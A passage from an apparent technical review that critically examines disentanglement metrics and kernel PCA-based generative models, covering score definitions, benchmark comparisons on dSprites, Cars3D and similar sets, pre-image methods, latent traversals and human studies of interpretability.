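| dSprites | 737,280 | shape (3), size (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) |
| 3D Shapes | 480,000 | floor, wall and object colour (10 each), size (8), shape (4), orientation (15) |
| Cars3D | 17,568 | type of car (183), viewing angle (24), elevation (4) |
| SmallNORB | 4,860 | type of toy (5), viewing angle (18), elevation (9), lighting (6) |

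The first three sets are computer-generated, and SmallNORB consists of photographs of toys taken under controlled conditions. In all four, every combination of factor values appears equally often, so the factors are independent.

### MIG and SAP

The mutual information I(z; g) is the number of bits that a feature z reveals, on average, about a factor g. It cannot exceed the factor's entropy H(g), which is 1 bit for a factor with two equally common values and 3.3 bits for the ten floor colours. To compute the mutual information gap (MIG), one finds the two features that reveal most about each factor and averages the difference over all factors:

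MIG = average over g of [I(best feature; g) − I(second-best feature; g)] / H(g).

Suppose there are two one-bit factors and two features. The features share 0.8 and 0.3 bits with the first factor, and 0.1 and 0.6 bits with the second. The gaps are 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so MIG is 0.5.

MIG rewards a code that keeps each factor in a single feature. If a model stores the first factor perfectly in two features, both share 1 bit with it and the gap is 1 − 1 = 0, even though either feature is enough to recover the factor. MIG also doesn't directly penalise a feature that holds several factors. One feature with four values can encode both one-bit factors completely, and if the second feature is constant, both gaps are 1.

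The separated attribute predictability score (SAP) works the same way but uses prediction instead of mutual information. For each feature i and factor j, one trains a classifier to predict the factor from that feature alone and records its score Sᵢⱼ. SAP is the difference between the two highest scores for each factor, averaged over all factors. It therefore also falls when two features encode the same factor. If Sᵢⱼ is the classifier's accuracy, a two-valued factor can contribute at most 0.5, because even the second-best feature can reach an accuracy of 0.5 by guessing.

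### DCI and IRS

Eastwood and Williams were one of the two groups that split disentanglement into three properties in 2018. Their scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI) correspond to modularity, compactness and explicitness. One trains a regressor to predict each factor from all m features together, then reads off how important each feature i was for each of the K factors j. Let Rᵢⱼ be this importance, and let pᵢⱼ be Rᵢⱼ divided by the feature's total importance for all factors. The disentanglement of feature i is

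Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ, with logarithms to base K.

It is 1 if the feature matters for one factor only and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score is an average of the Dᵢ that gives important features more weight. Completeness uses the same formula the other way round. If qᵢⱼ is Rᵢⱼ divided by the total importance of all features for factor j, then

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ qᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ, with logarithms to base m.

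Informativeness is the regressors' prediction error, so lower is better. When there are only two factors, a feature whose importance is split 90 to 10 between them gets a disentanglement score of just 0.53.

The scores depend on the regressor. The kernel studies used lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero, and random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit nonlinear relations. If two features are identical, a random forest tends to split the importance between them. Lasso's penalty is the same however the weight is divided, so lasso may assign all the importance to one copy and give a perfect completeness score.

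The interventional robustness score (IRS) measures how stable a feature is when one factor stays fixed and the others change. Hold factor j at one value, find the feature's largest deviation from its average there, and average this deviation over all values of the factor to get rᵢⱼ. Let rᵢ be the largest deviation when every factor may change. The feature's score is

IRSᵢ = maxⱼ (1 − rᵢⱼ/rᵢ),

and the overall score is a weighted average over the features. IRS rewards features that respond to one factor only, and copies do it no harm.

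Small examples make the differences clear. Let a and b be independent factors, each −1 or 1 with equal probability. For the table, we assume that SAP uses accuracy and that the DCI regressor shares importance equally between equally useful features.

| Code | MIG | SAP | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, a, b | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 |
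| a + b, a − b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last code, every feature mixes both factors equally, yet IRS is 0.5. When a is fixed at 1, the feature a + b is 0 or 2, so it deviates by 1 from its average of 1. When nothing is fixed, it deviates by up to 2, so IRS is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Unlike a MIG of 0.5, an IRS of 0.5 can therefore occur when the features are completely entangled.

### Constr-DRKM with a few hundred images

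Tonin and colleagues compared Constr-DRKM with β-VAE on training sets of 50 to 800 images. Each experiment used five random seeds, and 4,000 randomly chosen images served for scoring. They varied β from 2 to 6, and they varied the relative weight of Constr-DRKM's two layers from 0.01 to 25. These are the mean scores and standard deviations for Cars3D with 800 training images and β = 4:

| Score | Constr-DRKM, random start | Constr-DRKM, kernel PCA start | β-VAE |
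|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | 0.843 ± 0.044 | 0.785 ± 0.000 | 0.752 ± 0.145 |
| MIG | 0.012 ± 0.010 | 0.040 ± 0.000 | 0.010 ± 0.011 |

Both versions of Constr-DRKM have a higher average IRS than β-VAE, but five runs are too few to establish the difference. The β-VAE scores have a standard deviation of 0.145, so their average has a standard error of about 0.065. The version with the random start averages 0.091 higher than β-VAE, which is only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference. The version with the kernel PCA start is higher by about half a standard error.

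There is better evidence for the difference in consistency. The variance of β-VAE's IRS was about eleven times that of Constr-DRKM with a random start. When Constr-DRKM started from kernel PCA, the standard deviation was zero, which implies that all five runs used the same training images. This standard deviation therefore does not measure how much the score would change with a different sample of 800 cars.

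The kernel PCA start clearly has the highest MIG score, but that score is only 0.040. On average, the best feature for a factor carries more information about it than the second best by only 4 per cent of the factor's entropy. None of the three models came close to giving each factor its own feature. The random start had the highest IRS and nearly the lowest MIG, so which version of Constr-DRKM looks better depends on the score. The starting point may matter because MIG depends on the axes, which the constraint leaves undetermined.

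An IRS near 0.8 is also less impressive than it looks. Cars3D has 183 types of car, so each type appears about 22 times in a sample of 4,000 images. If a feature is pure, normally distributed noise, its largest deviation is typically about 2.2 standard deviations among 22 images and about 3.8 among 4,000. Estimating IRS directly from these deviations gives the noise a score of about 0.4 instead of 0, so a random code would have been a useful baseline.

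On SmallNORB, the two methods had similar MIG scores, and β-VAE had the better median IRS. But β-VAE's IRS ranged from about 0.5 to almost 0.9, while Constr-DRKM's varied much less. Constr-DRKM was also more consistent in IRS on the other datasets, but not always in the other scores. Tonin and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform similarly overall with few training images, and that Constr-DRKM is less sensitive to random seeds and settings.

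Changing the weight given to each layer had little effect on Constr-DRKM, except on the two smallest dSprites training sets, where giving the first layer more weight helped. For β-VAE, a larger β raised the IRS on Cars3D, but values of 5 and 6 lowered it on SmallNORB. Constr-DRKM may have been stable partly because the researchers appear to have scored the features of its first layer, which the weight of the second layer would affect only through joint training. They fixed the code at ten features, and the model had ten in its first layer and five in its second.

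Other settings mattered more. In three-layer models trained on 100 images, choosing the number of components poorly lowered the SmallNORB scores considerably, and no number was best on every dataset. With 400 training images from Cars3D, three layers gave about twice the MIG of one or two layers but hardly changed SAP. However, a third layer did not consistently improve the scores across datasets.

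Tonin and colleagues chose the two-layer and three-layer configurations because they were among the best in their tests. The scores they used require the true factors, so a user with unlabelled images couldn't choose the same way. The selection also meant that Constr-DRKM's architecture was partly tuned, whereas β-VAE kept the encoder from its original paper.

### Stiefel-RKM on full datasets

Pandey and colleagues trained Stiefel-RKM on whole datasets and repeated each experiment ten times. They compared it with the ordinary VAE, β-VAE, FactorVAE and InfoGAN. FactorVAE adds a penalty for dependence between features across the dataset. InfoGAN trains an image generator against a network that learns to detect fakes, and rewards the generator for making some of its inputs recoverable from the images. All models had comparable networks and the same number of features.

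The researchers computed DCI, MIG and SAP with a public software library, using 5,000 images to train the DCI and SAP predictors and 3,000 to test them. The table shows the DCI disentanglement scores. Stiefel-RKM has three versions: one without noise, one with the simpler noisy loss and one with the split loss.

| Dataset and regressor | No noise | Noisy | Split | VAE | β-VAE | FactorVAE | InfoGAN |
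|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, lasso | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| dSprites, forest | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 3D Shapes, lasso | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 3D Shapes, forest | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Cars3D, lasso | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Cars3D, forest | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

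Some version of Stiefel-RKM has the highest score in every row, but the best version varies by row, and each competitor has only one version. The split version alone beats all the competitors in five rows, the noisy version in four and the noise-free version in three. Most standard deviations are 0.03 or less, though those of the VAE and InfoGAN reach about 0.2 in three rows each. Stiefel-RKM's lead on 3D Shapes with lasso is far larger than the spread between runs, but its lead on dSprites with a random forest (0.35 ± 0.02 against 0.34 ± 0.02) is smaller than the spread.

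The completeness scores follow a similar pattern. On 3D Shapes with lasso, the noise-free version scored 0.71 and the best competitor, β-VAE, scored 0.54. On Cars3D with a random forest, the scores were 0.38 and 0.37.

The higher scores did not come with lower image quality, whereas with β-VAE they often do. Pandey and colleagues measured quality by the statistical distance between small patches of generated and real images, so lower is better. On 3D Shapes, the noisy version scored 1.04, compared with 1.32 for FactorVAE and 3.25 for β-VAE. On Cars3D, FactorVAE did slightly better than all three versions.

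The average prediction error, which measures informativeness, was between 0.95 and 1.07 on dSprites and between 1.16 and 1.41 on Cars3D, for all models and both regressors. If the factors were scaled to have variance one, as is common, always guessing the average would give an error of 1. In that case, the regressors learned almost nothing about these factors, and it is hard to interpret how important a feature is to a prediction that fails. On 3D Shapes with a random forest, the noise-free version had an error of 0.51, so its scores there are easier to trust.

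A smaller experiment tested whether the kernel PCA part of the model contributes to disentanglement. It used 8,000 images from 3D Shapes with four varying factors:

| Model | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, forest | Completeness, lasso | Completeness, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiefel-RKM, no noise | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gen-RKM | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Autoencoder, then PCA | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

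All three models used the same networks, except that the plain autoencoder had extra linear layers. Including kernel PCA in the training raised disentanglement by 0.05 to 0.09 and completeness by 0.09 to 0.22, compared with applying PCA afterwards. The standard deviations were 0.01 or 0.02, so this is fairly good evidence that the kernel PCA term helps, at least on these images. The gain in disentanglement is much smaller than the difference between datasets. With lasso, the noise-free model's disentanglement was 0.40 on these images and 0.76 on the full 3D Shapes dataset.

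### Gen-RKM and the choice of regressor

In the original Gen-RKM study, Pandey and colleagues used a subset of dSprites with ovals and hearts at 32 × 32 positions, and treated the two position coordinates as the factors. They also used Teapot, a set of rendered teapots with five factors. They reported single scores without error bars. The table compares Gen-RKM's DCI disentanglement with the best result among VAE, β-VAE, InfoGAN and β-TCVAE, a β-VAE variant that targets dependence between features.

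| Dataset and number of features | Lasso: Gen-RKM | Lasso: best competitor | Forest: Gen-RKM | Forest: best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites subset, 2 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| dSprites subset, 10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Teapot, 5 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Teapot, 10 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

Gen-RKM leads in three of the eight comparisons, and one of those leads is only 0.01. Pandey and colleagues attribute the good lasso result with two features to the number of features matching the number of factors. They argue that with ten features, the additional components mostly contain noise, which hinders training. But in one Teapot test where the numbers also matched, Gen-RKM did worse than with ten features. Pandey and colleagues suggest that the poor random forest scores in that test may come from fixing the regressors' settings in advance.

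With two features on dSprites, the same code gets a disentanglement score of 0.72 with lasso and 0.05 with a random forest. The prediction errors help explain the difference. The forest recovered both coordinates almost perfectly, with an error of 0.03, but it used both features for each coordinate. Lasso separated the features neatly but missed much of their relation to the coordinates, with an error of 0.64. The forest's score probably describes the whole code better, although traversals of the two components did appear to move the shapes vertically and horizontally.

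### How fair are the comparisons?

The training sets in the Constr-DRKM study were very small for a neural network. Even the largest contained less than 5 per cent of Cars3D and about 0.1 per cent of dSprites. The study therefore compares the methods only on small training sets. The Stiefel-RKM study uses much more data, but its model also uses neural networks, so its results do not apply to kernel PCA with a fixed Gaussian kernel.

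Pandey and colleagues did only limited tuning of the methods they compared with Stiefel-RKM. They tried values around those suggested by the methods' developers, then used β = 3 and a FactorVAE penalty weight of 12 on every dataset. A separate search for each dataset might have narrowed the gap. The Constr-DRKM study was more informative here because its plots include all five values of β. The Stiefel-RKM study also set the number of features to the true number of factors, which helps any method that must not spread a factor over several features.

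Researchers at KU Leuven developed all three kernel models and ran all these comparisons, which no independent group appears to have repeated. The code for Gen-RKM and Stiefel-RKM is public, so others could repeat the comparisons with more datasets and properly tuned competing models.

### The lesson of 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues, who proved that disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions, also trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods and seven datasets, and scored them with several metrics. Random seeds and hyperparameters often mattered more than the choice of method, and a poorly tuned model with a lucky seed could beat a well-tuned one with an unlucky seed. The researchers found no reliable way to pick the good models without using the true factors.

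This weakens any comparison based on one setting and a few seeds, including those in the kernel studies. It also supports Tonin and colleagues' interest in consistency, since a user without labels cannot pick the best of many runs. But a method can be consistent and still return an entangled code every time. Initializing Constr-DRKM with kernel PCA removed all variation between runs, and its MIG on Cars3D was still only 0.040.

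Locatello and colleagues also tested whether higher disentanglement scores make a code more useful, and found that models with higher scores did not seem to need fewer labelled examples to learn a later task. Pandey and colleagues summarise the finding on agreement between metrics as a correlation whose strength depends on the dataset. On Cars3D, Constr-DRKM had the better IRS with a random start and the better MIG with a kernel PCA start, so the two metrics ranked these versions of the model differently.

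### Errors built into the metrics

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the metrics themselves. They built codes directly from known factors, usually with five factors and 1,000 samples, rather than taking them from trained models. They knew how well each code separated the factors, so a wrong score could only come from the metric. Earlier reviews by Sepliarskaia and others (2019) and Carbonneau and others (2022) found that metrics can rank methods differently and are sensitive to their own settings. Joshi and colleagues trace such errors to assumptions about the factors and the code that are built into each metric.

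One assumption is that the factors are independent. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a metric common in research on identifiability, pairs each factor with one feature and averages the absolute correlations. Suppose the factors a and b each have variance one, and the features are a + b/2 and b + a/2. If the factors are independent, each feature has a correlation of 0.89 with its paired factor. If the factors have a correlation of 0.9, this rises to 0.99, even though the features mix the factors exactly as before. In the experiments, the MCC of entangled codes rose as high as 0.97 when factors were correlated.

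DCI disentanglement makes the opposite error and penalises good codes when factors are correlated. MIG can do the same. If two one-bit factors agree in nine cases out of ten and each has its own perfect feature, each feature also carries 0.53 bits about the other factor, so MIG is only 0.47 out of a possible 1. The image sets used for the kernel models avoid this problem because their factors are independent. The same scores would be much harder to interpret for real photographs, where factors such as the shape and colour of fruit are correlated.

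DCI disentanglement can also overlook missing factors. Joshi and colleagues found that a code that had lost nine of ten factors still got a perfect score, because each remaining feature followed only one factor. IRS has the same weakness, since a code whose features all copy the same factor scores 1. The high IRS of Constr-DRKM on Cars3D therefore doesn't show that its features cover all three factors. The informativeness score is meant to detect such losses, so DCI disentanglement should be read alongside it.

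DCI disentanglement can also be too high for entangled codes and too low for disentangled ones when a code has more features than there are factors, which makes the Gen-RKM comparison harder to interpret. On the dSprites subset, the random forest score of an ordinary VAE rose from 0.01 with two features to 0.73 with ten. The larger code may have separated the two coordinates, but the extra features could also have inflated the score.

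A random code can get a positive score if there are many features and few samples. Its MCC grows roughly as √(2 ln m / n), where m is the number of features and n the number of samples. Ten features and 4,000 images give only 0.03, but 1,000 features and 100 images give 0.37. The effect on MCC would therefore be negligible in experiments the size of the kernel studies, but the effect on IRS is substantial because there are few images of each car type.

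None of the metrics that Joshi and colleagues examined was reliable in every setting. R² was the most robust. It measures how well a linear regression recovers the factors from the whole code. But it gives a rotated code the same score as a disentangled one, so it cannot show whether individual features match individual factors.

A list of true factors may contain redundancies. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit described by temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines the resistance, and resistance and current determine the voltage, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. A code with one feature for temperature and one for current is enough to determine all four quantities, but existing metrics score it as if it had lost two independent factors.

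## Can people read the components?

Computing a disentanglement score requires a list of true factors but no human reader. Testing whether a person can say what a feature stands for requires showing them the feature. The weights of an RBM unit form a picture, but a kernel PCA component may have no exact pre-image, in which case it can only be shown approximately.

### The pre-image problem

With a Gaussian kernel, one can think of φ(x) as a bump centred on x, the function that gives the similarity of x to every possible data point. The feature space contains all weighted sums of these bumps, but only single bumps correspond to data points, as Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues explain in *Kernel PCA and De-Noising in Feature Spaces* (1999). A component is a sum of many bumps, some with negative weights, so it has no exact pre-image. With other kernels, a position can have more than one pre-image.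 For example, the kernel (x·y)² maps x and −x to the same position.

Mika and colleagues therefore look for the data point z that comes closest to a target position Σᵢ γᵢφ(xᵢ). With a Gaussian kernel, φ(z) always has length one, so the closest z is the one that maximises the inner product Σᵢ γᵢk(z, xᵢ). Setting the derivative to zero gives

z = Σᵢ γᵢk(z, xᵢ)xᵢ / Σᵢ γᵢk(z, xᵢ).

Because z appears on both sides, Mika and colleagues solve for it by fixed-point iteration. They compute the right side from a guess for z, use the result as the next guess, and repeat until the guess stops changing. The iteration can become unstable when the denominator is close to zero, in which case they restart it from a different guess.

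In an example with the points −1, 0 and 1 and the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2), the weights of the first component are proportional to −1, 0 and 1. Starting from z = 1, the iteration gives 1.31, 1.16, 1.22 and 1.19, and settles at 1.20. This is the best pre-image of the component, but the angle between φ(1.20) and the component is still 47 degrees. Starting from −1, the iteration settles at −1.20, which is the best match for the same component with its sign reversed. The component contrasts the two ends of the line, but each pre-image shows only one end.

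Mika and colleagues drew components this way for 3,000 handwritten digits. The leading ones looked almost the same as those of ordinary PCA, apart from their signs. The two methods differed more when they reconstructed a handwritten 3 from its first 20 components. Ordinary PCA came close to the original digit, while kernel PCA produced a more typical 3. The kernel version helps remove noise, but it also removes peculiarities that a reader might want to see.

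The picture also depends on the method used to find the pre-image. N'konzi and Klus (2026), in *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA*, note that kernel PCA with a linear kernel gives the same features as ordinary PCA, but most pre-image methods are not guaranteed to give the same reconstructions. They derive a method that has this guarantee. In their experiments, it performed about as well as the best existing methods and kept working in settings where those failed drastically.

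### Pictures made from averages

Studies of generative kernel PCA mostly use a simpler method, the kernel smoother:

1. Choose a hidden vector h*.
2. Compute how similar the point it describes would be to each training point xⱼ, which is Σᵢ k(xⱼ, xᵢ)hᵢᵀh*.
3. Rescale these similarities to lie between 0 and 1, and keep the S most similar training points.
4. Average those points, using the similarities as weights.

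If S = 3 and the similarities are 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the new image consists of 50 per cent of the first training image, 30 per cent of the second and 20 per cent of the third.

A traversal changes one latent feature step by step and shows the data point generated at each step. With a kernel smoother, each generated point is a blend of training data. If two blended faces wear glasses at different heights, both pairs appear faintly. No pixel can be brighter than it is in the brightest of the blended images, so the traversal cannot show values outside the range of the data. For example, with training points −1, 0 and 1 and a linear kernel, ordinary PCA would map a score of 10 to the point 10, but the smoother never returns anything above 1. A gradual change in the traversal may also be a cross-fade between two groups of images rather than a property that varies gradually in the data.

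Weighted averages remain in use because the alternatives also have problems. *Curveball Steering* (2026) applies kernel PCA to the internal activations of AI models. It describes exact pre-images as generally intractable and reports that a weighted average was more stable than a regression method. Pandey and colleagues call the pre-image problem ill-conditioned, meaning that small changes in the target can cause large changes in the answer. In most of their image experiments they trained a decoder instead, as Stiefel-RKM does. A decoder can produce images that are not averages of training data, but those images depend on the decoder as well as the component.

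### Digits, faces and heartbeats

In *Latent Space Exploration Using Generative Kernel PCA*, Winant, Schreurs and Suykens built a tool that lets a user change the components and watch the generated data point change. They used Gaussian kernels and the kernel smoother throughout.

The first dataset contained 1,000 handwritten zeros and 1,000 ones. The first component turned zeros into ones. The second seemed to follow the digit's orientation. The zeros varied less along it, which makes sense because rotating a zero changes it less than rotating a one. The third squeezed the zeros together.

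The second dataset was more revealing. It contained 1,720 photographs of people lit from different directions, taken from the Extended Yale Face Database B. The images became brighter along the first component, and the light moved from one side of the face to the other along the second. Winant and colleagues checked the second interpretation against the recorded lamp positions and found that photographs lit from the left lay in one half of the plot and those lit from the right in the other.

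They then plotted images of one person as the lamp moved sideways at a constant height. The images followed a roughly circular path through both components, because a lamp far to the side lights less of the face. If the second component simply held the lamp's position, the images would have formed a straight line along it.

Winant and colleagues conclude that kernel PCA disentangles the level of illumination from the position of the light, because one can vary them separately. But the lamp's intensity was the same in all the photographs, apart from some images without a light source. The lamp's angle did vary, and it takes up two components, just as position on a line took up two features for the points −1, 0 and 1. Both components have plausible names, but neither represents the angle by itself.

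The third dataset contained 785 heartbeats from electrocardiograms, some normal and some paced by a pacemaker. The components separated the two kinds, and a traversal gradually changed the shape of a normal beat. Winant and colleagues suggest that a clinician could use such traversals to judge whether the separation is physiologically meaningful, but they did not test this with clinicians. The normal beats came from four patients and the paced beats from four others, so the components may partly reflect differences between patients.

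Another test used 130 photographs of two people. Moving along the fourth component sometimes turned one person smoothly into the other, but in one example the change was not smooth. Winant and colleagues regard this as a major limitation. Their method mainly detects global features such as lighting and has difficulty with small, local ones such as eyes. They attribute this to its reliance on highly correlated input, which for faces means the photographs must be aligned. The smoother probably adds to the problem because it averaged 45 photographs for each generated face, which blurs small details more than lighting.

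### Traversals towards a cluster

*Generative Kernel Spectral Clustering* gives the user directions that each represent a cluster, instead of single components. In kernel spectral clustering, the points of each cluster tend to lie along a line through the origin of the component space. The 2025 model fixes the directions of these lines in advance, as far apart as possible. For three clusters, the directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. An extra term in the training objective pulls each data point towards the nearest direction, and a neural network decodes positions in the component space into images.

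Moving outwards along an arrow shows the features that the model treats as typical of that cluster, and moving past all the real data exaggerates them. In images of clothing, the two trouser legs became more distinct and the shoulder straps of a dress more prominent. Other components showed differences within a cluster, such as the difference between sleeveless tops and T-shirts.

These results are illustrations. The paper does not report how well the clusters match the real categories, and nobody outside the research team had to identify a cluster from its traversal. It mentions only one clustering measure, average membership strength, and uses it to choose settings for the clothing data. The exaggerated images are also hard to check, because that region has no real images to compare them with.

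### Tracing a component back to the inputs

Some data, such as measurements of 50,000 genes in a tissue sample, are hard to interpret as pictures. It may be more useful to ask which inputs a component depends on. In ordinary PCA, readers can see this directly from the weights, because each input has a fixed weight in each component. In kernel PCA, an input's influence differs from one data point to another.

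*Kernel-PCA data integration with enhanced interpretability* handles this by drawing arrows on a plot of the components. At each data point, the arrow shows which way the point would move if a chosen input increased. But the user has to know which inputs to draw. Briscik, Dillies and Déjean (2023), in *Improvement of variables interpretability in kernel PCA*, turned the arrows into a ranking of all inputs, a method they call KPCA-IG. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−c‖x − y‖²), the rate at which a component score changes with input p is

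−2c Σᵢ αᵢk(x, xᵢ)(xₚ − xᵢₚ),

where αᵢ is the weight of training point i in the component. KPCA-IG computes this rate for every component it keeps and combines them into the length of the arrow. The input's importance is the average length over all data points.

For the first component of the points −1, 0 and 1, the rate is 0.86 at the middle point and 0.19 at each end, so the average is 0.41. The average does not show that the input matters mostly in the middle. The ranking also uses the arrows' lengths and ignores their directions, so it does not show whether an input raises or lowers a component, or which of several components it affects.

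Briscik and colleagues applied the method to 257 liver samples with 54,613 gene measurements each. The samples came from tumours, healthy tissue and the non-cancerous liver tissue of cancer patients. The first two components roughly separated tumours from the rest, although kernel PCA did not use the labels. The 25 top-ranked genes included TTC36, which was less active in tumours and may suppress them, and CDK1, which was more active in tumours and which other studies link to a worse prognosis.

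The ranking contains information. Kernel PCA separated two clusters better with the top-ranked genes than with genes taken in any of several random orders. But the scores of the top 25 ranged only from 0.410 to 0.428, with standard deviations of about 0.12 across samples, so their exact order means little. The top gene, ARPC5, was one of four that did not differ visibly between tumours and other tissue. The literature check also had no control. Researchers have studied many genes in connection with cancer, and a search for 25 randomly chosen genes would have shown how many matches to expect by chance.

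Briscik and colleagues used three benchmark datasets to test whether the genes selected by KPCA-IG preserved known groups of samples. On the largest dataset, clustering with the top 150 genes had an accuracy of 0.58. An older kernel method, which shuffles one input at a time and needs far more computing time, reached 0.60, and two methods without kernels reached 0.45 and 0.38. On the smallest dataset with only ten genes, one of the methods without kernels did better than KPCA-IG. These scores measure how useful the selected genes are, not whether anyone understands the components better.

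Others have since combined kernel PCA with similar tools. *Supervised Multiple Kernel Learning approaches for multi-omics data integration* (2024) used KPCA-IG to trace the components that mattered most to a neural network back to genes. In *A New Framework for Multi-Line Analysis Combined Kernel PCA and Kernel SHAP*, Takeuchi, Akaho and colleagues (2026) applied kernel PCA to the brightness of 13 molecular emission lines at 683 positions in a galaxy. They interpreted four components physically with the help of Kernel SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs by estimating how the output changes when different combinations of inputs are missing. Earlier studies with ordinary PCA had mostly stopped at two. They also compared their interpretation with molecular abundances from a separate physical analysis, which is a stronger check than whether the components can be given plausible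 names. However, the four components may not correspond to four physical processes, because kernel PCA can use several components for one factor.

### Tests with people

In the kernel studies so far, the researchers decided what the components meant. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, developed a way to test whether other people understand a model's features. Participants adjust a generated image with sliders, one per latent feature, until it matches a target image closely enough. Those who understand the sliders should succeed more often and with less trial and error.

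The study recruited participants online and compared three models on two datasets with known factors, dSprites and Sinelines. Sinelines consists of curves that each combine a straight line with a wave. The "true factors" model had one slider for each real factor. Fifteen people tried all three models on each dataset.

| Dataset | Model | DCI disentanglement | Targets matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% |
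| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 51% |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 63% |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83% |

People did better with more disentangled features, which supports the common assumption that disentanglement helps readers. But participants rated the VAE for dSprites above 6 on a seven-point difficulty scale and the one for Sinelines at about 4, even though both had the same score of 0.40. In interviews, one user described two of the dSprites sliders as moving the shape diagonally. On Sinelines, another user quickly found separate sliders for the slope and height of the line.

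Ross and colleagues also tested the static traversals that papers usually print. Participants saw a new example and had to say whether one feature was low, medium or high, using either a traversal or sets of typical examples. This task did not reliably distinguish the models. On Sinelines with typical examples, people were right 81 per cent of the time with the entangled autoencoder but only 65 per cent with the true factors. Interviews suggested that this was because participants matched pictures by eye without working out what the feature meant. Some true factors were also hard to judge from still pictures. For instance, a shape rotated by almost 360 degrees looks the same as one that has barely rotated. A printed traversal is therefore weak evidence that people understand a component, and the interactive tool of Winant and colleagues would be better suited to testing this.

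On handwritten digits, where nobody has a list of true factors, participants matched 38 per cent of targets with a five-feature autoencoder, 62 per cent with β-TCVAE, and 73 per cent with a version of β-TCVAE trained with digit labels. The labels gave that version a separate control for the digit, which participants found especially easy to understand.

Later studies tested principal components directly. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) had 138 people use sliders to adjust faces generated by the neural network StyleGAN2. Each slider moved the network's internal code along one leading principal component. These components resemble the features of Stiefel-RKM, which are principal components of an encoder's codes, although StyleGAN2, unlike Stiefel-RKM, was not trained together with the PCA.

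Dang and colleagues tested between one and ten sliders. Each additional slider cut the odds of a higher interpretability rating by 34 per cent and increased the number of adjustments by an estimated 19 per cent. Small preview images along the sliders reduced the number of adjustments, but the study found no evidence that they made people faster or more accurate. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once. Winant and colleagues used 10 components for digits and 20 for faces, so even if each component were readable alone, a person might struggle to use them together.

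*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether components are easier to read when they follow the local shape of the data. Fifteen students recreated images of wild animals using either ordinary principal components or components computed separately for each neighbourhood of similar images. The results were about equally accurate, but the local version took more time and more steps. Participants found both versions slightly opaque, particularly when one slider changed several things at once. The two versions also had different interfaces, and 15 people are too few to detect small differences.

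None of these three studies tested kernel PCA, a restricted kernel machine or an RBM, but they suggest that kernel components will be hard to read where they mix factors. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) describes StyleGAN's principal components as sometimes recognisable but often entangled, and replaces them with controls designed to have names.

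### Naming components afterwards

People can nearly always find some name for a change they see. In interviews, Ross and colleagues let participants label the sliders of the digit models. Participants labelled one β-TCVAE feature "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0", having started from different digits and noticed different changes. A researcher who names a component after looking at one traversal could have chosen any of the four. Participants agreed much more on the label-trained model, and several independently described the same slider as rotation or skew.

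Selecting which components to show makes the problem worse. Suppose a meaningless component has a 10 per cent chance of producing a traversal that looks like something familiar. Among 20 such components, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will, and any that do are the most likely to appear in a paper.

People may also name components correctly but name too few to explain a model's output. Winant and colleagues used traversals to explain why a novelty detector treated some handwritten zeros as unusual. Along the first component, most zeros were either thin and wide or thick and narrow, and the unusual ones lay in between. But the researchers interpreted only two of the detector's 20 components, as they acknowledge, so a particular zero may have been unusual because of one of the other 18.

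A better procedure is to write down the component's name first and then test it on new data. People who have not seen the original traversal could try to predict, from the name alone, what the component will do to a different starting image. One can also compare the name with measurements, where they exist. For the Yale faces, "position of the light" seemed right in the generated images, and the curved path through both components was visible only in the recorded lamp angles.

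## Do the features explain what a model does?

A component whose name holds up on new data describes the data correctly, but no model need be using it. For the component of the Yale face photographs that follows brightness, one could make three claims:

- **It describes the photographs.** Comparing its scores with measured brightness tests this.
- **It is a working part of the model that learned it.** Kernel PCA alone only outputs scores, so this claim needs a program that uses them, for example to reconstruct or classify faces. The program's output must depend on the component.
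- **It describes another model.** Suppose someone runs kernel PCA on the internal activations of a face-recognition network, finds a component that follows brightness, and concludes that the network relies on brightness.

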